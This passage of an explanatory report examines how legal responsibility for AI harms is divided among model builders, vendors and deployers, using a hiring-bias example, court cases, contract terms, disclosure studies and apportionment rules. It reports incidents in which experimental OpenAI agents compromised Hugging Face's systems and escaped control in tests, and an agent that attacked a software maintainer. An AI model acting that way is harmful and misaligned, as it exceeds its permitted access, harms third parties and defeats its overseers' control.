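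Another ruling made the case harder to prove. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June a judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. The ruling may encourage companies to test their tools, since a bad result is less likely to be used against them. But it may also keep the best evidence of discrimination from the people who need it.

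More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group. Bot Mutiny reports the company's argument that for most of them "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened them. Workday also says that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence that the features are fair, because most job applications fail anyway and a modest bias would show up in rejection rates, not in individual stories. But applicants whom the software never assessed cannot blame it for their rejections, so Workday's first argument is strong if there are many such applicants.

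The court has decided that a vendor can be liable. It has not decided whether Workday discriminated or how much the employers would owe. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools look only at qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Few people have brought similar suits. Experts told Claims Journal that this may be because such cases are complicated and many applicants do not know when employers use AI.

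### Google's summaries and Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have found it easier to assign responsibility when a company's own AI gives information to the public. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that found Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

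The ruling settles whether Google can leave the risk to its users or to the websites it summarises. It is less informative about AI supply chains, because Google builds the model, runs the search engine and publishes the summaries. Schneier does not treat the decision as final and writes about what will happen "if the German ruling holds". A Canadian musician is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely called him a sex offender.

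An earlier Canadian decision applies more directly to deployers. In 2024, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount that its website's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The passenger did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong. Schneier would extend this approach to all AI agents. The law would treat them as agents of whoever deploys them, and the deployer would answer for them as an employer answers for its staff.

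This approach gives the victim someone to sue, which is its main attraction. In the hiring example, that would be the employer, which has the least ability to correct the model. The employer could then try to recover any damages it pays from the vendor if their contract allows it.

### Can a company blame the AI?

California has banned the kind of defence that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, a 2025 law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that no one could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In the hiring example, neither the vendor nor the employer could defend itself by saying that the AI decided, but each could still blame the other.

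Connecticut has a similar rule for employment. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026, employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

California's attorney general also sued a model builder on 16 November 2026, bringing a case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face incident and others like it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It treats the incident as the result of a company's decisions, in line with Blycha and colleagues' view of foreseeability.

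OpenAI both built and ran the models, so the case does not raise the usual dispute between a builder and its customers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is relying on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Compensating Hugging Face is not the main aim of the case.

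The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each user OpenAI had misled. But the orders and the surrender of profits might matter more to the company. In August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, and said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

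These incidents also started a national argument about who should pay. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, preferred existing liability law to new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, President Trump's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm".

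Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to deal with harm done by AI systems, and few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

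On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for new civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also raised the idea of a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. His support suggests that the largest builders may accept some liability, though they can afford it more easily than smaller competitors.

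### Would more liability help?

Supporters of liability argue that companies take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of Google's AI summaries contained mistakes, and expects the prospect of damages to make the company improve them. He also warns that if companies weren't liable for AI errors, they would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software, because they would have to pay for a person's mistakes but not for the software's.

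The other main reason for strict liability is compensation. A fine or a safety standard may protect future patients, but it does not pay to treat someone who has already been injured. Strict liability also puts the cost on the company that profits from the product, and the company can spread that cost across its customers through prices or insurance.

Both arguments are weaker because causation is hard to prove. With equal pass rates, the hiring tool would have passed 25 of the 100 older applicants instead of 16, so nine of them lost a place because of the bias. But the tool rejected 84 older applicants, and if nothing else distinguishes them, each has an 11% chance of being one of the nine. In an ordinary negligence claim, each would have to show that the bias more likely than not caused their rejection, so all 84 could fail even though the tool harmed nine of them.

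A group claim can avoid part of this problem because the evidence is the pattern across all the applicants. Lin made a similar point when she let the Workday applicants proceed together, saying that their claims would "rise and fall together". If she now agrees to break up the group, each applicant would have much less money to bring a case and would need to prove much more.

A successful claim is worth little if the company cannot pay. A start-up with six months' money left may take risks that a richer company would avoid, because it has little to lose in a lawsuit. Joint and several liability helps only if another liable company is solvent. The EU directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot collect from anyone.

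Small firms may also struggle to bear a liability they cannot predict. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would deter many companies from deploying AI agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Some of that deterrence would be welcome, because a vendor that cannot afford to test its hiring tool, or to compensate the applicants it harms, leaves them to bear the losses. But liability could also drive out a careful small vendor that cannot find an insurer, leaving the market to larger companies whose tools are no fairer.

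The EU directive lets a manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software supplier whose component it uses, though the injured person can still sue the supplier directly. This protects a small supplier with a large customer, but the hiring vendor is a small customer of a large model builder. If such a vendor's product did injure someone, the vendor could owe the victim the full amount and then have to pursue the much richer model builder for its share.

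## How do companies pass responsibility along, and can records show who held it?

Whether the hiring vendor can recover its losses from the model builder depends largely on their contract. The builder usually writes it, and a small vendor accepts it by opening an account. In a warranty disclaimer, the builder declines to promise that the model will suit the vendor's purpose. A liability cap limits how much the builder can owe the vendor. An indemnity is a promise to pay the other party's costs if an outsider sues that party.

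### What model builders leave to their customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that use its API, require the customer to "evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case" and decide whether a person should review them. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise accurate outputs. A hiring vendor that used this API would have to check for itself whether the model treats older applicants fairly.

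OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", though it promised that the service would match OpenAI's documentation. A vendor could therefore complain if the documentation was wrong about age bias, but not if it never mentioned the subject.

Both companies limit their liability to what the customer paid them in the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. OpenAI has revised its agreement since 2025 but kept the twelve-month cap. The 2025 version made exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

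When every contract in an AI supply chain caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, most of the loss can stay with the company nearest the victim. Suppose the rejected applicants win €500,000 from the employer. The employer can recover at most its €100,000 annual licence fee from the vendor, and the vendor can recover at most the €30,000 it paid the builder that year.

| Party | Pays | Recovers at most | Bears at least |
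|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | €500,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| Vendor | €100,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| Builder | €30,000 | Nothing | €30,000 |

The loss could fall this way even if the builder's model caused all of the bias. The vendor might not get its €30,000 either, because it would have to show the builder broke a promise or a legal duty, and the builder promises little under "as is" terms. The caps bind only the companies that agreed to them, so an applicant with a valid claim against the builder could still sue for the full amount.

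Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against claims that the models' outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise about discrimination. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the protection if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature, altered the output or combined it with another company's product. A hiring tool combines the model with other software, so its vendor may have little protection even against copyright claims. Anthropic has a similar exclusion.

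In return, the customer indemnifies the builder. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers had to cover claims related to the applications they built, and the liability cap did not apply. If the applicants sued OpenAI over the hiring tool, the vendor could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages. Anthropic asks for less, requiring customers to cover claims related to the data they submit or to breaches of its usage rules, except where Anthropic broke the law. But CVs are submitted data, so a vendor might still have to pay for Anthropic's defence.

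It can be hard to tell whether an indemnity applies. According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), someone may have to reconstruct how a user's prompts, fine-tuning and other companies' tools produced an infringing output. The paper proposes a simpler rule, under which the builder pays if the copied work appeared too often in its training data, and perhaps passes the cost on to a data provider. The rule would require specially prepared data and a training method that limits each item's influence. It would also be hard to adapt to age bias, which comes from a pattern across thousands of records rather than from a single work whose copies can be counted.

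### How the terms distribute risk

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) compared the November 2025 consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. Two people read each set of terms using a list of 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped resolve disagreements. All six companies made users liable for both inputs and outputs and accepted no liability for either, but none explained how users could control the outputs.

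Pandit and colleagues argue that this gives users duties they cannot fulfil. The company chooses the model and adds its own instructions to each request, while a user who gets a harmful answer can only reword the question. Pandit and colleagues also cite Edwards and others, who analysed 13 companies' terms and suggest that AI companies are presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's posts. The comparison is weak because an AI company's system generates the answers its users receive.

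A clause in the terms of Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, could keep failures hidden. It barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. A vendor that accepted such terms and found a serious problem with the model might break its contract by voluntarily telling a regulator.

Programmers face similar terms. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The companies typically let users own the code the tools produce and make them responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to indemnify them.

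Treude found that the terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, no matter how much the agent did unsupervised. OpenAI now tells users of its agents, "You are responsible for actions they take". Treude also notes that companies rarely show these duties in the product, so developers may see them only when they open an account. The hiring vendor's engineer may never learn that her company has agreed to do all the checking.

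These studies analyse wording and do not show how courts would apply it. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, and Pandit and colleagues think some of the consumer terms may be unfair under EU law. That law protects individuals, so it would not help a small vendor.

Model builders can pass responsibility upstream too. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* require shops that supply it with product data to indemnify it, and cap OpenAI's own liability at $1,000. A company's bargaining power may therefore matter more than its place in the supply chain.

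### Rules about what customers may do

Builders also restrict what customers do with their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and list employment as a sensitive area. It is unclear whether the hiring tool complies. The vendor could say that it does because recruiters review the top fifty applications and make every hiring decision, but the applicant ranked fifty-first could reply that no human reviewed hers.

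The builder would have trouble checking this, because it can see CVs arriving and scores going back but not which applications a recruiter opens. OpenAI used to require customers to register their applications and, for a time, to wait for its approval. It dropped both requirements in late 2022 and now uses automated and manual monitoring to look for violations. Monitoring can cover far more customers than individual review, but it mostly shows what customers send to the model, not what they do with the answers.

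Little public evidence shows how often builders enforce such rules. OpenAI warns that violators may lose access, but its policy includes no enforcement figures. All six companies in the study by Pandit and colleagues could suspend or close accounts for violations, but none had clear criteria for when to do so.

A rule can protect the builder even if the builder never enforces it. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer that breaks the usage policy must indemnify Anthropic against any resulting claims. If the hiring vendor broke a similar rule, the builder could ignore the breach for years, then use it to seek indemnity once applicants sued.

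A builder that publishes its model's weights can put similar restrictions in the licence. But it has to hear about a forbidden use from someone else, and it then has to go to court to stop it because it cannot cut off people who already have a copy.

### Dividing the work inside the vendor

Since the contracts leave the testing to the vendor, someone there has to do it. Many companies assign such work with a responsibility matrix, often called a RACI chart after the words "responsible, accountable, consulted, informed". For each task, the chart names who does the work, who approves it and answers for it, who gives advice and who hears the result. The hiring vendor's might look like this:

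| Task | Does it | Approves it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the hiring records for age bias | Engineer | Head of engineering | Data provider, lawyer | Product manager |
| Choose a fairness measure | Product manager | Chief executive | Engineer, lawyer, employer | Sales staff |
| Test the ranking by age at several cut-offs | Engineer | Head of engineering | Employer | Product manager, lawyer |
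| Decide whether to release the tool | Product manager | Chief executive | Engineer, lawyer | Employer |
| Retest when the builder updates its model | Engineer | Head of engineering | Model builder | Employer |
| Act on reports of bias | Support manager | Product manager | Engineer, lawyer | Chief executive, model builder |

The matrix makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is doing the testing. Each task has a single approver, so if the vendor releases the tool without testing it for age bias, the head of engineering has to explain why.

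But a matrix covers only the decisions someone thought to list. This one has no row for choosing what the tool predicts. The engineer made that choice when she trained the tool on interview invitations, and nobody else noticed it was a choice. The matrix also doesn't show whether people can do their tasks. The engineer's name appears in the third row even if she has no data on applicants' ages and only three weeks until the launch.

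The approver may also have a reason to approve too easily. If the head of engineering earns a bonus for launching on time, a failed bias test costs him money. In a company of five people, the same person may run the test and approve the results. The vendor could have its lawyer or an outside tester approve them instead, but that would help only if the new approver could stop the launch.

The vendor also has authority only over its own staff. It can list the data provider as "consulted", but the data provider can ignore its questions unless a contract or law requires an answer. The builder can update its model without telling the vendor, in which case the engineer would not know she had to retest. Even a complete matrix records only who was supposed to do each task, so an investigator needs other records to find out whether they did it.

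### Records that could trace a fault

Several kinds of document can help an investigator trace a failure. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it leaves out. An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software in a product. A decision log records what happened each time someone used the system.

| Record | Written by | Could reveal about the hiring tool | Would leave open |
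|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Data provider | The records favour younger applicants | How the vendor used the records |
| Model card | Model builder | How the general model did in age tests | How the fine-tuned tool ranks CVs |
| AI bill of materials | Vendor | Who sold the records, and which model the tool uses | Whether any of the parts is faulty |
| Decision log | Vendor and employer | An applicant's score, the cut-off and the model version | Why the model gave that score |

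The bill of materials would let the employer see past its accountability horizon, because it would name the data provider. But the data provider's managers, who hid the skew in their records from the vendor, could just as easily leave it out of a datasheet. Even people who document their work honestly overlook things. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Rao and others, who compared model cards with recorded AI incidents and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

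Decision logs often lack the details that matter in a dispute. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the professional association IAPP, Piernot and Ana Jankov argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who has the legal duty. But the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service tend to log inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieved, the cut-off or any later processing of its answer.

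In the hiring example, suppose older applicants passed at 90% of the rate of younger ones in June and at 60% by October. Over the summer, the builder updated its model, the vendor reworded the tool's instructions and the employer made its cut-off stricter. A log of CVs and scores, combined with the applicants' ages, would show that the gap had widened but not which change widened it. If the companies had recorded all three changes, an investigator could rerun October's CVs with one change reversed at a time.

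| Settings | Older applicants' pass rate as a share of younger applicants' |
|---|---|
| As in October | 60% |
| June's model restored | 83% |
| June's instructions restored | 61% |
| June's cut-off restored | 67% |

In this case, the model update caused most of the harm. The investigator could learn this only if the builder had kept the old model and was willing to run it. The employer has to answer to the applicants but cannot ensure either condition. Running the old model also would not show who was at fault, since the builder might have failed to announce the update or the vendor might have ignored the announcement.

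Companies have mixed motives for keeping good logs, because a log can prove that the vendor retested its tool, or that it saw a bad result and did nothing. If a court orders a company to hand over its records, a log that nobody kept can't be recovered. A useful log would also create a privacy risk, because it would hold thousands of people's CVs and ages. The companies could limit that risk by storing ages separately and deleting the log once the deadline for legal claims had passed.

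AI agents need another kind of record, because it may be unclear whom they are acting for. Blycha and colleagues point out that the technical standards agents use to identify themselves can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose an independent registry that would tie each agent to a person or company. Such a registry could have identified the person behind the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer, if that person had registered it. People who want to avoid blame have the least reason to register, so other companies would have to refuse unregistered agents.

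### What companies tell their investors

Outsiders rarely see a company's logs, but anyone can read the reports that publicly traded companies file with the US securities regulator. These reports must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues used the reports to check whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused.

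The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They had a language model sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. The model's labels closely matched a human's on samples of both. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before and after the event.

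| | In the next filing, the company disclosed the risk | In the next filing, it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It had disclosed the risk before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| It had not | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the incidents, companies never disclosed the risk in their filings. This happened when Google changed its search algorithms and cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. But when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Google had already disclosed that type of risk in its filings.

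Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They did so for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Discrimination fell in between, with more than half of the incidents undisclosed.

Companies that supplied AI systems had warned of the relevant type of risk before 58% of their incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used the systems. In the hiring example, the employer is closest to the applicants but would be less likely than the supplier to have mentioned the risk.

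Incidents seldom changed what companies disclosed. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning with details specific to the incident, and companies themselves reported only 33, or 1.7%. Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times, but only 6% of these disclosures came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the new disclosures came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when many companies added AI risks at about the same time. Companies seem to have responded more to general concern about AI than to their own failures.

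Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk went unmentioned in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Harms to society were an exception, with 99% undisclosed before 2024 and 96% since. Some of the improvement may be boilerplate, because one vague sentence can cover many incidents. In a sample of 94 incidents that the filings appeared to cover, the matching passage described the harm in 89, but only in general terms in 43 of those. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering a chatbot that made things up.

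Allmendinger and colleagues think the pattern reflects how much each kind of harm costs the company. A crash or a data leak can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, whereas disinformation harms the public as a whole and rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. But they could not observe these costs, so some companies may have left out risks that mattered to investors. An omission alone does not show that a company broke the law.

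The study also has little data on small or private companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the regulator. OpenAI was not among the companies studied, but it was linked to more incidents than any of them except Alphabet, Google's parent. A small hiring vendor would not file such reports. The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss harms that no journalist noticed, including most quiet rejections by a ranking tool.

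Even so, the results weaken the case for leaving disclosure to companies and investors. These filings are compulsory, but each company decides which risks are important enough to include, and companies rarely report incidents in them. The study did not count incidents that companies may have announced elsewhere, such as on their websites. But purely voluntary reports would give companies even more freedom to leave out embarrassing failures.

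A more specific duty might work better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. They suggest requiring companies to report harm done to other people whether or not it affects profits, or having public authorities fine companies for it so that investors start to care.

Contracts can weaken the second approach. If the hiring vendor has agreed to indemnify the model builder, a discrimination claim costs the builder less, and the builder has less reason to mention the risk to its investors.

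## By what rule should responsibility be divided?

Contracts tend to divide losses according to bargaining power, so a small vendor of hiring software can end up paying for a fault in a large company's model. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have proposed fairer rules, which divide responsibility according to each party's control, knowledge, profit, ability to prevent harm cheaply, or part in causing it. These rules often assign responsibility to different companies.

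### Control, knowledge and profit

The argument for dividing responsibility by control is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not change. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes assigning liability for AI according to the choices people made at each stage, from the developer who selects the training data to the user who writes the prompts. In one of its examples, a user mentions a school shooting to a chatbot that can search the web by itself, then asks for a map of a particular school and for nearby gun shops, and the chatbot raises no alarm. Responsibility would shift from the model's developer to the company that designed the chat interface if that company had cut the model's memory between messages and added no safeguards. By the same reasoning, the hiring vendor would answer for training its tool to predict interview invitations, and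 the employer for reading only fifty applications.

But companies can give control away. A builder that publishes its model's weights cannot stop anyone from using them to rank job applicants, and might say that this reduces its responsibility. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, argue instead that developers with less control over who uses their software bear more responsibility for what happens. That makes sense when the developers chose to give up that control.

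Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf also consider how risky the software is, how sensitive its data are and how general its purpose is. Someone who writes a good compiler, a tool that turns code into a working program, has little responsibility for the programs other people make with it. Someone who writes software that matches DNA samples has much more, because the data are sensitive and the purpose is specific. The hiring records are also sensitive and serve a specific purpose. A language model is as general as a compiler, but Grodzinsky and colleagues still hold its developers responsible for the data they chose to train it on.

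A knowledge rule would hold each party responsible for what it knew. The data provider's managers would answer for the skew in their records, and the employer for its strict cut-off. The rule also has to cover what a company should have known, as Thompson's standard does, because otherwise a vendor could avoid responsibility for a biased tool by never testing it.

The profit rule reflects an old legal maxim that whoever takes the benefit should bear the burden. Cen and colleagues describe an AI supply chain in which resources and control are concentrated at the top, while use and risk expand at the bottom. Dividing losses according to profit would shift some of the cost back up to companies that can afford it.

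However, it is unclear which profit should count. The model builder might earn €30,000 a year from the hiring vendor and billions from everyone else, while the employer earns nothing directly from the tool but saves on recruiters' time. A company's profit also has little to do with whether it could have prevented the harm. A data provider that sold its records cheaply would owe little, even if its managers had hidden the skew.

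### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar principle, from the economist Steven Shavell, to AI. It adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will spend too little on prevention.

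Suppose the data provider (D), the model builder (M) and the employer (E) can each take one precaution against age bias. For simplicity, M also covers the vendor's fine-tuning. D can check its records, M can test and correct the ranking, and E can compare rejections by age and adjust its cut-off. If none of them takes its precaution, the expected loss to applicants is €100,000.

| Who takes care | Loss avoided | Loss remaining | Cost of care | Total cost |
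|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| M | 20 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| E | 30 | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| D and M | 50 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| D and E | 40 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| M and E | 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| All three | 90 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

Some precautions work better together. D alone avoids 10 and M alone avoids 20, but together they avoid 50, because M can correct the ranking more accurately if D explains how the records are skewed.

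The total cost is lowest when all three take care. A rule that places responsibility on the single cheapest avoider doesn't work here, because any one of them acting alone brings the total down to 95. Making E pay for everything could still work if E then paid D and M to take care. That would cost E 20 and reduce the remaining loss from 70 to 10. But a real employer has probably never heard of the data provider, and its contract is with the vendor.

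Putting all the liability on the deployer can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which a doctor decides when to rely on an AI firm's tool. The doctor is liable if the tool performs worse for disadvantaged patients and relying on it leads to the wrong treatment for them. This liability can reduce those patients' access to AI. Depending on how strongly liability influences the firm's design, the doctor may use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate and too much again when it is high. An employer liable for a ranking it could not correct might likewise drop the tool and return to recruiters who were just as biased.

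### Dividing the loss by cause

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result according to what each party adds to it. In this case, D, M and E start taking care one after another, and each gets credit for the extra loss it avoids. Each party's share is its average credit over all six possible orders. D's care avoids an extra 30 if M is already taking care and 10 if M is not. M comes before D in half of the orders, so D's share is 20. The same method gives M and E 35 each, and the three shares add up to the full 90.

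Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, recommend this approach for damages that several wrongdoers owe to one victim. They show that a weighted version, in which some parties count for more, matches the process in an influential restatement of US accident law, which divides damages by causation and then by responsibility. A judge could use the weights to charge the data provider more because its managers knew about the skew. In an earlier paper, *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013), they prove that no group of wrongdoers can object to the divisions the weighted values produce, under their definition of an acceptable judgment.

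To calculate the shares, a court would need to know how much harm would have occurred under every combination of careful and careless parties. There are eight combinations with three parties and 1,024 with ten. The court would also have to decide what to compare each party's conduct with, and that choice can determine the result.

In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) divided the blame for an unfair system between its training data and its learning algorithm. They trained a model on 1,000 photographs to tell men from women. Only 21% of the photographs showed women, and only 5% showed black people. The model was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for black women. By their calculation, the algorithm accounted for 22.1 of those points and the data for only 0.8.

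The split is so lopsided because Yona and colleagues compared the algorithm with a perfectly fair one, such as a program that gives the same answer for every photograph. That program is fair whatever data it learns from, so the comparison makes the real algorithm look like the main problem. They note that a measure combining fairness with accuracy could shift some of the blame to the data.

In the hiring example, the data provider would want the court to compare the vendor's tool with drawing names from a hat, which is fair to every age group. The vendor would prefer a comparison with the standard method that all its competitors use. If the vendor used that same method, the formula would assign all the blame to the data provider.

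Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measure a party's causal contribution by counting how many other facts would have to change before the harm depended on that party's action. If that number is *N*, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every winning vote is decisive, so each winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1.

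Suppose either the skewed records or a biased language model would have been enough to exclude older applicants, but only because the employer set a strict cut-off. D and M would each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other thing would have to change before either's contribution was decisive. E's would be 1, because nothing else would have to change. These figures add up to 2, so a court could not use them directly to divide a bill.

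Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known. If D's managers expected a strict cut-off and thought there was an even chance that the model was already biased, their blame would be the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4. This definition captures part of the knowledge rule, but Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so managers who hid the skew could get the same score as managers who should have noticed it but did not.

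### How each rule would change behaviour

Ferey and Dehez are mainly concerned with dividing losses fairly after the event. Their shares can be a poor guide to preventing the next failure. Suppose the law made D pay 20/90 of whatever loss remained, and M and E 35/90 each, whether or not they had taken care. If D and M both take care, E faces this choice:

| E's decision | Loss remaining | E's share of the loss | Cost of care | E pays in total |
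|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take care | 10 | 3.9 | 25 | 28.9 |
| Do nothing | 50 | 19.4 | 0 | 19.4 |

E's care would cost 25 and avoid a loss of 40, so it is worth taking. But E would bear the whole cost and receive only 39% of the benefit, so E does nothing. D and M still take care, though M saves only 0.6 by doing so, paying 34.4 instead of 35.0. The total cost is 70 instead of 55. If D and M each expect the other to be careless, no one takes care, and the total cost is 100.

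Under a negligence rule, a party that takes due care pays nothing towards the loss. If only one party is careless, it pays all of the remaining loss.

| Party | Cost of care | Payment if it alone is careless |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 40 |
| M | 15 | 60 |
| E | 25 | 50 |

Each party now saves money by taking care when the others do, so all three take care and the total cost is 55. However, the applicants bear the remaining loss of 10, because no one was negligent. Strict liability would compensate them, but if it used the fixed shares above, E would stop taking care.

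When several parties are careless, the court has to divide the loss between them. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) finds that the Shapley value gives the right incentives, as long as it applies only to negligent parties that act at the same time. If D, M and E were all careless, they would owe 20, 35 and 35 respectively for the harm that care would have avoided. Each could avoid its payment by taking care, which would cost only 5, 15 and 25 respectively. The same shares that failed when every company had to pay regardless of care therefore work when careful companies are exempt.

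A stricter test of causation can undermine a negligence rule. If a court held D and M each liable only for harm that would not have happened without that party, neither would be liable when the skewed records and the biased model were each enough to exclude older applicants. Lando and Schweizer show that everyone may then be careless because they expect the others to be. The NESS test avoids this problem because it counts both the records and the model as causes.

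### Would a court know what due care was?

A negligence rule works only if courts can recognise due care, which may be hard for hiring tools. The EU's technical standards are late, and people who test AI systems for fairness often lack the training to do it well. A court that based due care on common practice might therefore set the standard too low. If it accepted deleting birth dates as due care, for example, M could do that at almost no cost and escape liability for a biased ranking.

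Uncertainty about enforcement also weakens the rule. Suppose the other parties take care, and a careless party has only some chance of having to pay. E would save money by being careless if that chance were below 50%, because care costs E 25 and liability would cost it 50. The threshold is 25% for M and 12.5% for D. The chance of having to pay depends partly on whether anyone sues, and many rejected applicants never learn that an employer used AI.

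Ordinary people can apply a test of reasonable care to AI, but not always consistently. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault after reading about harm involving AI systems. Some considered whether a party "exercising reasonable care for themselves and others" would have acted the same way. In a scenario about confidential information, one juror gave the AI system 2% of the fault, while another gave it 20% despite thinking it was "up to the deployer" to teach the system not to reveal secrets. An AI system has no money, so a court that accepted such a verdict would have to decide who paid the system's share.

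A clear minimum standard would help more than a more precise way to divide blame. For example, a regulator could require vendors to compare pass rates across age groups at the cut-offs their customers use, and employers to report the results each month. Courts would then have something definite to check, and an engineer could show the requirement to a manager who wanted to skip the test.

### Minimum standards can backfire

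A weak standard can make matters worse if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets minimum levels of safety. It builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which analysed how the builder of a general model bargains over revenue with the firms that adapt it.

In the simplest version, the regulator announces its rules and the two companies agree how to share revenue. The builder then brings the technology to a safety level *B*, and one downstream firm raises it to a final level *F*. Revenue grows with final safety, while the cost of each company's work grows with the square of the improvement it makes. If the builder's share of revenue is *s* and the other constants are 1, the profits are:

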